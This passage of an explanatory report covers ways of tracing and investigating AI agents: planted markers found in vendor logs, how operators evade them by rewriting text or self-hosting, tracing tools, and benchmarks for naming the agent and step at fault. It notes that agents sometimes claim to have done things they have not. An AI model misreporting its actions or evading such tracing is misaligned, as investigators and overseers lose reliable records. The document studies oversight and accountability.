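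A simple code should be enough to trace most unintended effects, since an operator who meant no harm has little reason to hide. In the tests, the vendor's search found every code that reached the model. Some codes don't reach it because software strips hidden text from a web page, transcribes a code wrongly from a telephone call, or loses it when summarising a long conversation. Codes in visible text and file names reached the model most often.

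An operator who does want to hide can rewrite everything the agent reads before the vendor receives it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the text's meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose. The authority secretly picks a few of these properties from a longer list and works them into the text. The vendor then uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them. The table gives results for five planted properties.

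| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches are a serious problem because the vendor has to search every session in the window. With 10,000 conversations, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent candidates. Requiring six of nine properties lowers the rate to 0.2%, or 20 candidates, but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. If the agent is still active, the authority could plant a second set of properties, which would reduce the 150 candidates to two or three if errors in the two rounds were independent. That assumption is optimistic, because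 a conversation that matches once by chance is more likely to match again.

The researchers used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and 15 purpose-built hacking exercises, so the results may differ on a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

In the targeted rewriting, software searched for every listed property and replaced those it found. This worked well in conversations, but it damages text the agent needs. When the researchers planted nine properties, the rewriting removed 28% of the named people, places and organisations and 27% of the numbers, and the vendor still found 85% of the conversations.

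An operator can avoid the search without rewriting anything by running the model on its own machines, which leaves no vendor log. The method also fails if the agent has already finished its work, because it will never read the code. It therefore could not have helped Australia's authorities, who learned of the Medicare access months later. If an agent runs on a stolen key, the search leads to the person it was stolen from.

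### Privacy and the power of vendors

The search works only if vendors store what their customers' agents read. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, records about agents become records about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. Many business customers don't want vendors to store this data, and some vendors offer them options without logging. Google's no-logging option in 2024 still kept logs for 72 hours, so an authority would have had three days to make its request.

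The method could also identify people who have harmed nobody. A government could plant a code on a page about a banned protest and ask vendors which customers' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting requests only from authorised parties, logging every request, and having the vendor or a legal process review a match before anyone acts on it. The vendor would run the search internally, so the authority would not see unrelated customers' sessions. These limits are sensible, but they offer little protection where the government seeking the name also decides who is authorised.

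Vendors would gain power too. They would run the search, help choose how many properties count as a match, and decide whether to suspend an account. They would also keep each request secret from the operator, so a wrongly matched customer might not know there was anything to dispute. The design relies on the vendor to search honestly, which is a lot to assume when the vendor may be the operator, as OpenAI was on DseWiki.

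### Recording actions as well as statements

Finding the owner gives investigators someone to ask for logs, but the logs may not contain what they need. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a case at Anthropic in which a research agent missed information that users could easily find. The developers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools. They located the failures only after adding tracing, which records the steps of live runs.

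A trace from the harness can leave out most of what happened. Suppose an agent writes and runs a clean-up script, then reports that it removed some temporary files. The harness logs one command and the agent's report, but the script may have deleted 3,000 files, including some that were not temporary. The report can't replace a list of those files, because agents sometimes claim to have done things they have not, as in many of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected.

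AgentSight, an open-source tool from 2025, records the agent's exchanges with the model and the resulting activity on the computer. It runs outside the agent's code and uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the operating system's core. Some of these programs copy messages to the model just before they are encrypted and its replies just after they are decrypted. Others record when a program starts, opens a file or connects to a network.

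AgentSight then joins the two records. It tracks which program started which, so anything the script starts is still attributed to the agent. It also looks for events that closely follow a reply from the model, and for details that appear in both records, such as a file name. A second language model analyses the combined record for problems. The developers report that all this slows the agent by less than 3%.

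In the clean-up example, an operator could see which files the script deleted and which of the model's replies led to the deletions. The link is still an inference, and it could be wrong if another program deleted a file at the same moment. AgentSight also records only what happens on the computer where it is installed. At PocketOS, it could have recorded the request to Railway but not the deletion of the volume. Only someone who controls the computer can install AgentSight, so outsiders still depend on the operator to share what it finds.

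### Naming the agent and the step

A full record can run to more than a hundred steps, and someone still has to find the step that caused the problem. The 2025 Who&When benchmark tests whether language models can do this for teams of agents. Given the log of a failed run, the model must name the agent responsible and the step at fault, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

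The step responsible for a mistake is often not the one where the mistake becomes visible. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. The responsible step is the misreading, which the later steps only repeated.

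*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best early methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Researchers now usually report results separately for the benchmark's two parts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists these as 58 hand-crafted logs, some very long, and 126 logs from automatically generated teams. Its method, EMFA, traces how an error spreads before choosing a step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks newer models directly to attribute the failure.

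| Method | Results from | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Liao and colleagues | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One early prompt with the whole log | Liao and colleagues | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | Liao and colleagues | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
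| BLADE | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

Step accuracy started very low and has risen a great deal. On the generated logs, the early prompt did worse than random choice. The Claude figures are uncertain because, judging from the percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested only 28 hand-crafted logs, so one more correct answer would have added 3.6 points. A tool that finds the step a third to a half of the time can help a developer decide where to look first, but it is not accurate enough for deciding who should pay for damage.

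The benchmark's answers are also open to question, because experts agreed on them by reading the logs and did not test them by correcting the chosen step and running the team again. Different readers may have good reasons to choose different steps, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts more than one attribution for each failure.

*Who&When Pro* creates the errors instead of relying on expert opinion. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserts a mistake, which has produced 12,326 failures with a known source. Inserted errors seem much easier to find. BLADE identified the right step in 80.9% of the benchmark's failures from Magentic-One, but in only 31.0% of the hand-crafted logs, which came from the same system.

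Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can leave clues to their location. They trained a simple word-based classifier that reads one step's reasoning at a time, so it cannot compare a step with earlier ones. In 311 failures from one text-game agent, it found every error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. The insertion process had also left no written reasoning after the error in nearly all these runs, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models the researchers trained on these answers scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the later steps also contained reasoning.

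On a different benchmark with natural failures, a similar classifier found only 20.0% of errors and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. High scores on inserted errors therefore don't reliably predict how well a tool would investigate a real incident.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a log alone cannot establish why an agent failed, because something that often accompanies failure may not cause it. They recommend rerunning the agent from a saved state with only the suspected cause changed.

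Restoring that moment exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed these differences. They arose because the saved copies did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 states matched. The differences never changed the final result, and a fixed program stood in for the language model, so their practical importance is still unknown.

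### A wrong price that two agents would have written

Even a perfect rerun can give a misleading answer. Suppose agent A writes a wrong price into a shared sheet. One second later, agent B goes to write the same wrong price, finds it already there and stops. If A had not written the wrong price, B would have, and the sheet would still be wrong. Under the but-for test, A is therefore not a cause, although only A wrote the price.

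Philosophers call this preemption, because A acted before the backup could. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles it. In the version Halpern published in 2015, an action is a cause if changing it, while holding some other facts as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome. If preventing the outcome requires changing several actions together, and none can be left out, each is part of a cause.

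| Situation | A writes | B writes | Price wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| A does not write, and B responds | No | Yes | Yes |
| A does not write, and B still does not write | No | No | No |

The but-for test compares the first two rows. Halpern's definition also allows a comparison with the last row, which holds fixed the fact that B wrote nothing. There is no wrong price in that row, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because once A has written the wrong price, it stays wrong whatever B does.

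This result depends on knowing that B came to the sheet and stopped without writing the price. If the investigator knows only that A and B both meant to enter the wrong price and that it appeared, there is no separate fact about whether B wrote anything to hold fixed. Preventing the outcome then requires changing both agents' plans, so the same definition makes A and B joint causes, and B shares the blame for a price it never wrote.

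To distinguish the two agents' roles, an investigator needs the sheet's edit history, with reliable times, and a record that B read the cell and did not change it. Ordinary logs often omit decisions not to act. The investigator also needs to know how B would have responded to an empty cell, which may require reading B's instructions or rerunning it. If B belongs to another company, its operator may not share the instructions or allow a rerun.

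The result of the but-for test also depends on how the outcome is defined. If a customer bought at the wrong price during that one second, A passes the test for that sale, because B had not yet acted. If both agents copied the price from the same faulty supplier list, the list was a but-for cause of the wrong price, and correcting it would do more good than replacing A.

### Audita's gate, grade and rerun

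Du and Chen apply Halpern's definition in Audita, a system for investigating accidents that involve teams of agents and robots. Each agent signs its commands, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. Audita seals these messages in a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

The first step is a "production gate", which asks whether a command's intended effect happened and contributed to the outcome. If B had sent its price but the sheet had rejected it as a duplicate, the gate would remove B's command. Audita then grades the remaining actions:

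Grade = 1 ÷ (number of actions changed + number of facts held fixed)

An agent whose action passes the but-for test gets a grade of 1. In the pricing example, the calculation changes A's action and holds one fact fixed, so A's grade is ½ and B's is 0. If the agents had submitted the price together, and either submission would have been enough to cause the error, preventing it would have required changing both actions, so each agent's grade would be ½. Unlike Shapley values, these grades are not shares of the harm and need not add up to 1.

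Before reporting an action as a cause, Audita reruns the events with that action changed and checks that the risk of the outcome falls. It also checks whether the agent broke a duty, because a dishonest agent can make an innocent agent's action a cause. For example, a saboteur could program a robot to drop a crate only if a scheduler sends its usual morning message. Without that message the crate would not fall, so the scheduler's grade is 1. But the scheduler broke no duty, so Audita would report it as involved but not at fault.

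Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, where its errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of those of a standard language-model judge. They also built a benchmark, CulpaBench, from the structures of real robot accidents. On it, Audita recovered the intended responsibility exactly, assigned no blame for genuine accidents and gave the same verdict when the record was forged. The language-model judges always assigned blame to someone. Du and Chen designed both the method and the cases, so Audita's CulpaBench results show only that the calculation works when the causal structure is clear, which it often isn't after a real accident.

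Audita's requirements would also be hard to meet outside a controlled site. An exact rerun needs a fixed copy of the model that handles one request at a time. With a vendor's hosted model, investigators can only repeat the run many times and estimate how much the risk changes. Audita cannot detect influence that bypasses the messages it records. A and B influenced each other through a shared sheet, so Audita would not have detected the connection unless the sheet's reads and writes had also been recorded.

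### Failures between organisations

A factory that runs all its own agents can require them to use such a record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls this control by a single organisation singular governance. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. A marketplace could, for example, admit only companies that agree to hand over their agents' logs after an incident. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority can impose such a condition.

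Some failures in these settings come from interactions between agents. Suppose a supplier's agent raises the price of medical gloves whenever orders increase, and a shop's agent treats a rising price as a sign of shortage and orders more. One unusually large order starts the cycle, and by the afternoon a clinic that buys from the same supplier is paying double. Both agents followed their instructions, but neither would have doubled the price alone, so both are causes of the clinic's loss under the but-for test.

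To discover the cycle, someone would have to combine the supplier's prices with the shop's orders and find out how each agent responds to the other. The supplier can see the orders but not the shop's instructions, and the shop can see the prices but not the rule that sets them. The clinic has only an invoice. Neither company has to show the clinic its records, and each has a reason not to, since the records could become evidence against it. A court could order the companies to share them, but the clinic would first need some reason to suspect that this was more than an ordinary price rise.
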